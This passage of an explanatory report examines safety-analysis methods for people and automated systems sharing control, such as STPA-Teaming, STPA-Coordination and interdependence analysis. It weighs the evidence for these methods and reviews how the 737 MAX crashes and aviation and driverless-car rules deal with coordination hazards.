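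Kopeikin and colleagues give the example of a drone fleet in which a program proposes plans and an operator approves them. The operator might approve a plan so late that it no longer suits the mission. This might happen because the program updates its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing the latest version. Telling the operator to review plans more carefully would make the delay worse.

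### Sixteen combinations

Every example in the table of unsafe actions is about the software alone. But the danger of the software not braking depends on what the attendant is doing. An analyst can add "and the attendant isn't braking either", but nothing in basic STPA prompts them to check every such combination of software and attendant actions. Kopeikin and colleagues consider STPA powerful but say it needs more guidance on collaboration.

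Analysts can use STPA-Teaming, Kopeikin's extension of STPA, to look for unsafe combinations of control actions. These are sets of actions or omissions by several controllers that together create a hazard.

The shuttle's software and its attendant can each brake or not and steer or not. These four yes-or-no choices give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The analysts also need a context, because a combination that is harmless on an empty road may kill someone on a busy one. Suppose a person has stepped in front of the shuttle, which has room to stop or to steer round them on either side. Suppose also that a partner who acts alone does so smoothly.

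| | Attendant does nothing | Attendant brakes | Attendant steers | Attendant does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software does nothing** | Shuttle hits the person | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| **Software brakes** | Safe | May throw passengers | May throw passengers | May throw passengers |
| **Software steers** | Safe | May throw passengers | Turns may conflict | Turns may conflict |
| **Software does both** | Safe | May throw passengers | Turns may conflict | Turns may conflict |

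Of the 16 combinations, six are safe and one is a gap, because neither partner acts. The other nine are overlaps that could be dangerous, since the partners might brake twice as hard as either intended or steer towards opposite sides. The software doesn't brake in eight of the 16, but four of those eight are safe, so analysts would need more than a list of the software's omissions to identify the unsafe combinations.

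The table soon becomes unmanageable. Adding a remote operator with the same two controls would raise the number of combinations to 2⁶ = 64. If all three could also accelerate, there would be 2⁹ = 512, and the analysts would have to check all of them again for each context.

Kopeikin deals with this using an abstraction algorithm, which starts with a coarse description and adds detail where it is needed. For the shuttle, the analysts could first ask only whether each partner responds to the person, which gives four cases. If neither responds, there is a collision. If only one of them responds, everyone is safe, so the analysts can drop six detailed combinations at once and expand only the case in which both respond. If the shuttle also had a remote operator and a third control, they would start with eight cases instead of 512.

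An abstract analysis can also miss a danger. Suppose parked cars leave no room to steer round the person. Steering alone is now dangerous while braking alone is still safe, but both fall under "only one partner acts". Neogi and colleagues likewise say that refining the analysis can expose unsafe combinations that a more abstract version would miss.

### Adding the order of events

A partner can also take the right action at the wrong time. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore compare when each controller starts or ends its action, and list eight orderings for two controllers with two actions. For example, the software can start or stop braking before the attendant starts or stops steering, which gives four orderings. Swapping the two actions gives the other four.

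Many timing mismatches are harmless. It doesn't usually matter if a shuttle's software starts braking before the attendant stops steering round a parked van. But suppose a person is ahead, and the software stops braking before the attendant starts steering. For a moment nobody is controlling the shuttle, but this might look like a normal handover in a table that ignores timing, because both partners act.

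### From a combination to a design requirement

The analysts now ask how that could happen. In STPA-Teaming, they first examine each controller's own reasoning or program, then how the controllers work together, and then other causes such as faulty equipment.

The shuttle's engineers might have programmed the software to release the brake as soon as the joystick moves, assuming that anyone who moves it wants to take over. When the software brakes for the person, the attendant stumbles and grabs the joystick. The software then releases the brake and hands control to the attendant, who is only trying to stay upright and believes the software is still braking.

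Kopeikin defines nine dynamics of collaborative control to help analysts find causes in the way controllers work together. Analysts can use each one to ask a question about the shuttle.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Question about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The partners' beliefs about the process and each other fit together. | Does the attendant know that the software has released the brake? |
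| Lateral coordination | The partners coordinate directly with each other. | Can the software ask the attendant to confirm the handover? |
| Mutually closing control loops | The partners help complete each other's cycle of action and feedback. | Does the software rely on the attendant to say when the doors are clear? |
| Shared authority | More than one partner can act on the same process. | What happens if both steer? |
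| Transfer of authority | Control passes from one partner to another. | What counts as taking over? |
| Dynamic authority | What each partner may do changes during the work. | Can the attendant steer at any speed? |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who directs whom changes. | Whose command prevails in an emergency? |
| Dynamic membership | Partners join or leave. | What if the attendant gets off to help a passenger? |
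| Dynamic connectivity | Links between partners appear or disappear. | What if the joystick's signal drops out? |

The questions about taking over and about what the attendant knows lead most directly to the stumble. The analysts could then require the software to keep braking until the attendant has deliberately taken control, and to sound a tone when it stops braking. The engineers might meet this requirement by adding a button the attendant must hold down while moving the joystick.

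Under the new requirement, an attendant who wants to steer around the person may begin turning while the software is still braking, which is one of the nine overlaps. In Tempe, Uber made the opposite choice when it removed an overlap between two braking systems, which helped create a gap. The hospital would probably prefer the overlap, because a passenger who falls is usually hurt less than a pedestrian who is run over. But the analysts will notice this choice only if they run the new requirement through the table again.

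Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causes that a past hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Listing the combinations is the more mechanical part of the method. Neogi and colleagues write that analysts can currently use rules of thumb to find new causes, and that a general template showing these relationships explicitly would help them a great deal.

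### How can coordination itself be flawed?

Johnson had already extended STPA in a different way. STPA-Coordination adds steps in which the analyst studies how decision-makers coordinate and how flaws in their coordination could lead to unsafe actions. It guides the analyst with four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination. The elements include authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding, according to Stensrud and colleagues.

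In the shuttle, an analyst might ask about these five elements as follows:

- **Authority:** Does a new attendant know that attendants may override the software?
- **Communication:** Can the attendant hear the warning tone over a full load of passengers?
- **Feedback:** Does the software get any sign that the attendant has seen the person in the road?
- **Predictability:** Can the attendant tell in advance which crossings the software will slow down for?
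- **Common understanding:** Does "manual mode" mean the same thing to the attendant as it did to the engineers who programmed it?

The two extensions overlap in much of what they cover, such as "common understanding", which is close to Kopeikin's "cognitive alignment". They differ more in method. STPA-Teaming generates a list of combinations, so an analyst is unlikely to miss one that the diagram allows. STPA-Coordination may help an analyst find vague rules and poor signals sooner, but the analyst has to think of how each element could go wrong. A team with enough time could use STPA-Coordination's elements to look for causes of the combinations that STPA-Teaming lists.

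Johnson tested the method on plans to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside others in military and civil operations. It produced insights into dangerous coordination scenarios, as well as recommendations, that the official hazard analysis of those plans lacked.

### A wingman and a drone swarm

The US Department of Defense wants uncrewed aircraft that can fly as wingmen to human fighter pilots. *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design* (Pennington, 2024) applies STPA-Coordination to this "loyal wingman" idea for an air combat mission. The thesis, which Johnson supervised, lists 290 loss scenarios and causal factors and derives 83 design considerations from them.

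These are large numbers for a system that is still a concept, and a concept costs much less to change than a finished aircraft. But the totals don't show how many of the scenarios are likely, how many an experienced pilot would have thought of anyway, or whether the 83 design considerations would make the wingman safer. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) later covered the subject in the journal *Safety Science*, and Stensrud and colleagues based their analysis on that approach.

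Stensrud and colleagues studied real operators using a real system during their five-day Norwegian drone course. The course included a day and a half of classroom teaching, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Operators took turns as the mission operator, who gave the drones tasks and watched what they found, and the vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages and observers' notes, and analysed sessions from 1 February 2024, including one that high winds interrupted.

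Besides the trouble with alerts and authority, the operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would carry on with a task. This happened although the drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, and although the operators complied with the course's guidelines. Stensrud and colleagues therefore proposed a display that makes each task's status and each person's authority clearer, training with more changeable scenarios, and stronger automatic safeguards. (One safeguard is an emergency landing module called "Captain Sully", after the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River.)

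The paper concludes that the STPA-Coordination analysis achieved a completeness that ad hoc methods could not, and that the resulting changes directly improved coordination. It supports neither claim well, because it doesn't compare STPA-Coordination with another method and gives no measurements of coordination before and after the changes.

The researchers did the analysis because the course had already revealed coordination problems. The study shows that STPA-Coordination can sort known problems and connect them to remedies, but it is much weaker evidence that the method can predict problems nobody has seen.

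### Starting from the information that passes between partners

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, by Ben Larwood and two colleagues at the company Synoptix, describes a simpler method. The analyst diagrams what the person and the machine each do, marks every point where something passes between them, and asks how that exchange could go wrong. The analyst then traces each problem back to possible causes and forward to its effects.

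Analysts can look for coordination hazards by asking whether the person is using the machine's output as its designer intended, or misusing, abusing or ignoring it. They can also ask about the output itself, such as whether it is usually acceptable, whether it changes greatly when the input changes slightly, and whether it gets worse gradually or suddenly in unfamiliar conditions.

Larwood and colleagues invented an example in which an AI system recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to let an aircraft with a fuel emergency land sooner. In the example, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and the controller can accept the AI's new landing order or work out their own.

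The recommendation might keep changing, or the controller might not understand it in time. If this happens repeatedly, a controller may start to ignore the system, even when it is right, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. Possible causes include unusual data and software that reshuffles the order after every small change. Suggested remedies include a notice when conditions approach the system's design limits, and monitoring for controllers who accept or reject unusually many recommendations.

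This is a manageable way to examine a machine that gives advice, and its questions about AI output are more specific than STPA's. But an analyst who looks only at the exchanges in the diagram could miss one that should exist but doesn't. At Überlingen, the main problem was that TCAS sent nothing to the air traffic controller, so the diagram would have had no exchange to mark. Larwood and colleagues don't present the method as exhaustive.

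### Can a computer check the design?

If engineers describe a team precisely enough, software can check whether any sequence of events in the description breaks a safety rule. Neogi and colleagues report that a group led by Collins Aerospace did this for a pilot and a software copilot. The researchers modeled what the aircraft's components and the two partners were supposed to do, then checked whether the team as a whole would meet its safety requirements. They could also introduce faults or reassign tasks to see the effects. The modeling exposed conflicting assumptions as the researchers refined the partners' roles.

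Such a check can cover far more sequences than a person could, but only within the model. If the shuttle's engineers leave out the possibility that an attendant grabs the joystick for balance, the computer may produce a correct proof of safety that doesn't cover that case.

A group at Iowa State University identified this gap and developed STPA+, a variant of STPA, to address it. Analysts use STPA+ to look for dangerous scenarios missing from the model, such as those that come from wrongly defined safety constraints, before the computer checks the model. That order makes sense, though the proof still depends on which scenarios the analysts thought of.

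### Do these methods find more than older ones?

Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons they refer to, STPA found every cause that traditional methods found and many others, and took much less time and money. They also say that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts hadn't heard about, and only STPA found its cause.

Tests of that last kind could be very persuasive, because the analysts can't reason backwards from the accident. But Leveson and Thomas mention them in only one sentence and don't say how many there were. For details of some of the comparisons, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops, where people who tried the method and gave up on it are probably less likely to present.

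The evidence for the two extensions also comes from a small group of connected researchers. Leveson supervised both Johnson's thesis and Kopeikin's, and Johnson and Kopeikin each evaluated their own method. Johnson then supervised Pennington. Neogi, lead author on the NASA paper that describes STPA-Teaming favourably, had worked on the method with Kopeikin and Leveson, and NASA supported the research.

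Their findings may still be right, and the people who develop a method may well be the best at using it. But as with the Patriot reanalysis, whoever analyses a system second can build on the earlier work. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of a second look, researchers would need to have another team analyse the same system with the old method and count what that team added.

A method that finds more scenarios isn't necessarily better. Suppose one method produces 100 scenarios, of which 30 are real dangers, and another produces 300, of which 40 are real. The second finds ten more real dangers, but engineers have to examine 260 false alarms instead of 70, and they might get tired and dismiss a real danger.

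*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, a study by McCormack and Read, who are outside the MIT group, compared STPA with three other whole-system methods. Four analysts each applied one method to the same hypothetical workplace, and the researchers compared the results with a benchmark analysis. The analyst using STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. STPA also scored best on a measure that combines missed risks and false alarms.

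This is encouraging, but only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have done best because its analyst was the most capable. The study was about manual work, such as lifting, and didn't test STPA on a person sharing control with a machine.

Adriaensen (2022) came closer to that subject by trying the accident model behind STPA, and two other systems approaches, on a robot that works beside people. Each added something useful to the traditional view of risk. But the study tested whether the approaches are feasible for such robots, so we can't tell from it how many real dangers they would miss.

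### Would two analysts get the same answer?

Human factors researchers tested STPA and two other systems-based methods of hazard analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability when the same person repeated an analysis. Their agreement with a reference analysis was also weak to moderate.

Working in groups may help analysts find hazards. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested Net-HARMS, a different systems method, against an expert analysis. Individual participants did poorly, but their results matched it significantly better when the researchers pooled them.

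If each analyst independently finds 30 per cent of the real dangers, five analysts will together find about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). The actual gain would be smaller, because analysts with the same training tend to overlook the same things. The pooled list would also include every analyst's false alarms.

STPA-Teaming should make analysts agree more about which combinations to consider, because two people who start with the same shuttle diagram will get the same 16. They could still disagree about which ones are dangerous and why. An analyst who leaves the remote operator off the diagram will also miss every combination involving that operator, however carefully they count the rest.

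### How much work is it?

*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pennington's analysis of the wingman took 54 hours to model in SysML, a diagram language that systems engineers use. That is about a week and a half of full-time work, which is very little in the development of a combat aircraft, though it presumably doesn't include learning the method. The paper also notes that the later steps required more creativity and more knowledge of the system.

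*Unsafe Control Actions in the Time Domain* (Wijayratne, 2024) describes using STPA for experimental flight tests at Boeing. The team saw value in it and had little trouble with losses, hazards and control diagrams, which resembled what they already used. But listing the unsafe control actions "felt grueling" each time, so they turned to timing diagrams and a way to generate the list automatically.

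Language models can do some of this work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them to help complete an analysis and keep track of the results. A current model could probably write out all 512 combinations for the larger shuttle team in a few minutes, with a plausible danger for each. An analyst would still have to decide which dangers are real, and may miss errors among 512 fluent answers, much as an operator may miss the errors of a machine that is usually right.

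A serious attempt at STPA can also fail. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project wasn't producing what its sponsor expected. The auditors checked the work against 70 items from an industry standard for STPA. The team had fully addressed none of them, mostly addressed one, partly addressed ten, and not addressed 57. The other two didn't apply. In the team's defence, the standard came out only in March 2025.

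Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for the analysis. By contrast, they report that in another project the US Air Force took only about one to two weeks to train people and apply STPA before testing an aircraft flown by AI.

The audit makes a good case that the team never really did STPA. But Thomas helped develop the method and Young created a version of it for security, and if supporters credit every success to STPA and blame every failure on its users, no result can count against it. Blaming users would also be inconsistent for researchers who object when manufacturers blame operators for misusing a confusing machine. If capable engineers can work for years without noticing that they are leaving out most of the method, it is hard to use without help, and a buyer should include that help in the cost.

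### Do the methods prevent accidents?

Nobody seems to have shown that systems analysed with STPA or its extensions have fewer accidents than similar systems analysed in other ways, and it would be very hard to show. If a type of aircraft had one serious accident in every million flights and a better analysis halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 45 million flights with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By then the manufacturer would have changed the design many times for other reasons.

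Analysts can also find a hazard that nobody then removes. Before 2002, an analyst who listed the possible combinations of orders from TCAS and an air traffic controller would have quickly found the case where one order is to climb and the other is to descend. That conflict had already occurred in the near miss in Japan, but ICAO changed its procedures only after the collision at Überlingen.

Researchers could get more useful evidence without waiting for accidents. They could give several teams the plans of a system that later had trouble in service, with some teams using STPA-Teaming and others an older method for the same number of hours. They could then compare how many of the real problems each team predicted. The teams must not have heard about the trouble, so obscure cases would work best. Famous accidents such as Überlingen and Tempe would be nearly useless, particularly if the analysts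 use a language model trained on the investigation reports.

Researchers could also test predictions in a simulator before anyone builds the system. If the shuttle's analysts think an attendant might grab the joystick for balance, the hospital can put 20 attendants in a mock-up, brake hard, and count how many grab it.

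## What do designers, trainers and regulators do about coordination hazards?

Designers can build machines that are easier to follow, predict and redirect. Trainers can teach people to check a machine's work and to hand over control explicitly. Regulators require some of this, but mostly through separate rules on equipment failure and on usability. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes exposed a weakness in that arrangement, because the failure analysis relied on wrong assumptions about pilots.

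### Making a machine easier to work with

Christoffersen and Woods wanted users to be able to see what automation is doing and redirect it. Roboticists at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) later described three properties that designers can specify. A partner is observable if others can find out the relevant parts of its state, predictable if they can reliably plan their own actions around what they expect it to do, and directable if they can change what it does.

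An engineer could test all three properties in a mock-up of the hospital shuttle. The engineer pauses the ride and asks the attendant what the software is doing and what it will do in the next five seconds. The engineer then times how long the attendant takes to make the shuttle do something else. The same properties matter in the attendant, since the software may need some sign that the attendant has seen the person in the road.

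Showing people more information doesn't always help. In *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold. These alarms tend to sound either too early, and therefore too often, or too late to be useful.

They also describe an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check.

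The paper suggests making machines directable through policies, which are limits on a machine's behaviour that people can change without rewriting its program. For example, hospital staff could bar the shuttle from the ambulance entrance during an emergency and lift the ban afterwards. Such limits also make the machine more predictable. A machine that keeps adapting to its operator may be less predictable, because the operator can't settle into a way of working with it.

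### One row of an interdependence table

This signalling and checking takes time, so designers have to decide which information is worth sharing. Interdependence analysis, a method from the IHMC group, helps them decide. Designers break a job into tasks, list the capacities each task requires, and use colours to rate each possible performer and helper.

For a performer, green means able to do the task alone, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means able to do it only with help, and red means unable to do it. For a helper, green means that help would make the work more efficient, yellow means that help would make it more reliable, orange means that help is essential, and red means that the helper can't contribute.

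Here is a row for a driverless taxi that has stopped for a school bus, as in Austin. The ratings are invented.

| Task | Capacity needed | Option A: software decides | Option A: remote worker helps | Option B: remote worker decides | Option B: software helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to pass the bus | Tell whether its signals are on | Yellow: it sometimes misreads lights | Yellow: a second look may catch an error | Yellow: the picture may be blurred or late | Yellow: it can send video and its own estimate |

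If the designers choose option A, the worker must be able to see the lights well enough to judge them. The car must reliably wait for an answer, and the worker must know what it will do after each one. The answer must also have the effect the worker intends, which a "No" to a two-part question can't guarantee. If the worker would see only the same poor image that confused the software, the helper's rating should be closer to red, and the car should stay where it is.

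What a system does when its operator doesn't respond also matters. An experimental robot in 2001 showed its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If the operator didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself. That rule might be fine for a robot driving among rocks, but it would be a bad one for a vehicle near a school bus.

The IHMC group used its method to prepare for a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which operators remotely guided a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The group first recorded a successful attempt and had the robot replay it, but this often failed because the robot couldn't check its grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. The group then let the operator see each step in advance and change, repeat or skip it.

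During the hose tasks in the contest, the operator intervened in half of the 50 automated sequences. Eight sequences still failed, but the team recovered each time. It won with 52 points, ahead of 25 other qualifying teams, and the runner-up scored 39. Good programmers may have contributed as much to the win as the method did, and the contest rewarded finished tasks rather than safety. Still, the trouble with the hose shows that automating a step can remove a check that nobody had listed as a task.

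Many designers instead choose a level of automation for each function, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Critics object that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of work in advance. According to the National Academies, the researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley reply that the scales show different ways to share control of a function and help measure the effects on awareness and workload. The two approaches seem compatible, since a level describes who does what and an interdependence table adds what the partners need from each other.

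### Training, handovers and cross-checks

Airlines developed crew resource management for human crews, but pilots can apply much of it to automation. For example, one pilot can read an entry back before the other activates it, or call out each change of mode. A required callout is more likely to work than a reminder to watch the mode display, because the other pilot can notice a missed callout.

Neogi and colleagues note that the single pilot of a highly automated air taxi may have some advantages over the single pilot of a simpler aircraft, but will lack a second pilot and the teamwork that airlines train for. The automation would have to do some of the cross-checking that a second pilot does.

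Pilots also have a standard way of handing over control. One says "you have control" and the other replies "I have control". Many airlines and flying schools also require the first pilot to confirm the handover. This prevents moments when neither pilot is flying or both are. Automated systems often lack this exchange. Uber's software disengaged when Vasquez turned the wheel, with no step to confirm that she meant to take over. The button proposed for the shuttle's joystick would add that step.

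The UCLA group's driving experiment gives reasonable evidence that warning people before they take over helps. The evidence for crew resource management is more mixed. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed the research in 2001 and 2006 and found that trainees generally liked the training and that it sometimes improved what they knew and did, but they couldn't establish whether it made organisations safer. Most of that research studied people working with other people.

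Practice alone may not be enough, because the drone crews got worse at handling their supposed software pilot's mistakes. Trainers could have the simulated machine make plausible mistakes, not just stop working.

Training also can't cover everything. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of these incidents, and in over 45 per cent of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction, so the pilots had to work out what to do. Neogi and colleagues conclude that pilots will need enough awareness, time and skill to step in. Even then, it is unclear what a pilot could do if the system that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor air taxi fails completely.

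### What do the aircraft rules require?

US rules for airliners cover equipment failure in section 25.1309 and usability in section 25.1302. The failure rule requires manufacturers to limit how often equipment enters states that could destroy the aircraft, and to alert the crew when it does. Engineers list the possible failures, describe how they expect the crew to respond, and rate how serious each failure would be. According to Neogi and colleagues, a separate human factors team does the analysis that supports the expected responses.

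The usability rule dates from 2013. eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the government's online text as of August 2026, comes close to the three design principles:

- Controls and displays must let the crew know the effects of their actions, if safe operation depends on it.
- Equipment must behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous".
- The crew must be able to intervene in a manner that suits the task.

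Manufacturers must also show this for each system "in combination with" the others. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses almost the same wording in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

The rules address coordination to some extent. But the US usability rule covers only equipment that the crew use from their seats on the flight deck, so it doesn't apply to remote operators or air traffic controllers. It also doesn't require the equipment to track what the crew know or intend.

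The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the rule mainly in terms of error. In *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), it describes the aim as minimising design-related errors by the crew and helping them detect and manage the rest. The Navy missile launch would not fit that aim well, because the pilot followed the test plan correctly.

Neogi and colleagues argue that the rules implicitly treat the aircraft as a tool of pilots who are responsible for its safe operation. That view fits software that acts without a command, or against one, less well than it fits an altimeter.

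The FAA has since tightened the failure rule. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood that two failures combine to cause a catastrophe, when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight. It also makes the criteria more consistent between systems, so that fewer hazards are missed because requirements differ. These changes should help with hidden faults, but they address equipment failures, not hazards that arise when a pilot and a computer each do what they should.

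### What did the 737 MAX crashes expose?

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had added this software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX's new engines tended to raise the nose further when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. Two sensors measured that angle, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. The software then lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

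The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing had made four assumptions, which were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it wouldn't take exceptional skill or strength.
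- Pilots would act immediately to reduce any extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedure they had memorised.

On this basis Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Equipment has to meet less demanding requirements for a major hazard, so Boeing's optimism about the pilots lowered the standard for the equipment. Uber's reliance on an alert driver had similarly lowered the standard for its car's brakes.

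Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they didn't simulate the faulty sensor that caused the movement on the accident flights. The false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had several problems to identify at once, unlike the pilots in the simulator.

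A machine's failure can weaken its human backup. The fault that made MCAS act wrongly, for example, also made it harder for the pilots to see what was wrong.

Three crews faced such a fault, two of them on consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft. The first Lion Air crew eventually switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. The second countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully offset it at the end. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the motor too, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. Flight data suggest that the motor was later switched back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

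These crashes are a borderline case of coordination breakdown, because a working sensor would have prevented both. Software that compared the two sensors would very probably have prevented them too, without any change in what the pilots knew or did. The FAA (2022) listed reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues. It also listed MCAS's repeated commands, how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, and the crew's recognition and response.

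### What has changed since the crashes?

The NTSB (2019) told the FAA that its guidance made inadequate assumptions about how pilots respond to flight control failures. Congress addressed this in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, the maker of a new airliner will have to show that it used realistic assumptions about pilots' response times, based on tests or analysis and on what human factors experts generally accept. This requirement takes effect only once the FAA issues a related set of regulations.

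The same law requires the FAA to review manufacturers' training proposals independently. A manufacturer may not offer buyers rebates tied to the amount of training a new aircraft needs until the FAA has decided what training to require. This addresses a conflict of interest, since an aircraft that needs little new training is easier to sell.

Congress also required new airliners to have alerting systems that help crews decide what to deal with first. It exempted certification applications made before the law passed, but ordered separate safety enhancements for the 737 MAX. In December 2025, the FAA (2025) published a plan to evaluate these enhancements on the 737-10 and the other MAX models, and to monitor airlines as they retrofit aircraft in service.

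Regulators also asked the development assurance and human factors committees of SAE International, an engineering standards body, to address crew responses in safety assessments. Neogi and colleagues report that by 2025 the S-18H subcommittee had begun drafting reports on how specialists in the two fields should work together, starting with the stage at which engineers list failures and expected responses.

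Progress over those six years has been slow. Manufacturers test crew responses using their own internal processes, and as of 2025 the industry had no well-established document on how to validate assumptions about crews or how much evidence is enough. *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*, a paper from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, offers a method for predicting crew errors and 15 recommendations based on reports about the MAX. These may be useful, but predicting errors is only part of the problem.

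### European, military and road rules

EASA has gone further than the FAA in describing human–AI teams. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes cooperation from collaboration. In cooperation, an AI system helps a person reach their own goal, and the division of work is set in advance. In collaboration, the person and the system share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and they can change the division of work as they go. The guidance isn't binding, but in November 2025 EASA put formal specifications for trustworthy AI out for consultation.

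The distinction is useful because collaboration requires much more of both partners. A program can suggest a useful route without tracking the pilot's workload, but to take over the radio when the pilot is overloaded, it has to detect the overload, and the pilot has to know that it has taken over.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general safety standard from 2012, engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability. How thoroughly they check software depends partly on how much control it has and on whether someone or something could intervene in time. An optimistic assumption about intervention can therefore lead them to check the software less, as with the 737 MAX.

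CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a research outline from a robotics consortium at the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, isn't adequate for human–machine teams with advanced autonomy. Commanders remain responsible for such teams, so they need to know who is accountable for what. The outline also claims that no current method links a whole system's desired behaviour to software requirements that engineers can verify, and it suggests improving the next version of the standard, 882F.

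That claim seems too strong, since the Collins Aerospace group connected requirements for a pilot and a software copilot to requirements for the team, at least in a model. The outline also lists possible funders for further work, so its proponents have some interest in finding a gap. But they are right that the standard gives engineers little help with teams whose members share or exchange authority.

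The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, deals more explicitly with how operators and systems work together. It calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such interfaces would have given limited help to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the crew mainly lacked independent information about what was in the sky.

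Rules for driverless cars vary widely. In the United States, Senator Markey found that robotaxi companies set their own limits on communication delays. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is much more specific. A driverless car that can't continue by itself proposes a manoeuvre to a remote "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and put itself in a safe state. Separate German rules on remote driving took effect in December 2025.

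The German law is close to what seems to have been needed in Austin. It settles in advance what happens when the human and the automated system conflict, much as ICAO did for pilots when it gave TCAS precedence over air traffic control. But it would have helped only if the car had correctly detected the danger, because a car that no longer detected the flashing lights would have had no basis for refusing.

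Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the mismatch between authority and responsibility. While an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. That person becomes responsible again only after the car has signalled them to take over and they have had time to do so. The government planned to bring the main scheme into force in 2027. The scheme wouldn't protect someone in Vasquez's position, because Uber's car was still a prototype.

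### Should regulators require coordination explicitly?

Some of the regulators' own experts think the present rules leave gaps. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project with specialists from the FAA, EASA, Brazil's aviation authority, ICAO and NASA. The participants identified two known gaps, which are how safety assessments handle human factors and losses that occur even though nothing has failed.

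The participants also applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through the standard process, and found flaws that other teams had missed. They learned only afterwards what had gone wrong with those systems in service, so this was a fairer test than most of the evidence for STPA provides. However, Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and the report's conclusions come from the participants' own assessments. Most of them also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice, but they already knew what those problems were.

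A manufacturer could argue that existing rules already cover coordination hazards. They require equipment to be predictable and the crew to be able to intervene. Rule 25.1322 also requires alerts to be intelligible even "where multiple alerts are provided". If manufacturers and regulators applied these rules properly, they might not need new ones.

This objection is partly persuasive, because a new rule that merely told manufacturers to ensure good coordination would probably not have changed Boeing's simulator tests. Those tests would have been very different if a rule had required manufacturers to simulate the cause of each failure, with every alert it sets off. The case for explicit requirements is therefore strongest when they specify what to test or what the machine must do. It also seems stronger for remote operators, whom the flight deck rule doesn't cover.

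The other main objection is that there is no accepted measure of coordination to certify against. A higher coordination score in the drone research, for example, doesn't necessarily mean better teamwork. If a regulator set a minimum score, machines might meet it by exchanging messages at the right intervals and still leave their partners confused.

But regulators can test for particular dangers without a general score. They could put crews through a simulated handover and count how many end up in a hazardous state. If nearly all do, as with the runway change, the design has clearly failed. A good result is harder to interpret. Even if 20 crews all avoid the hazardous state, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one crew in 1,000 would end up in that state, a manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 crews without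 a failure.

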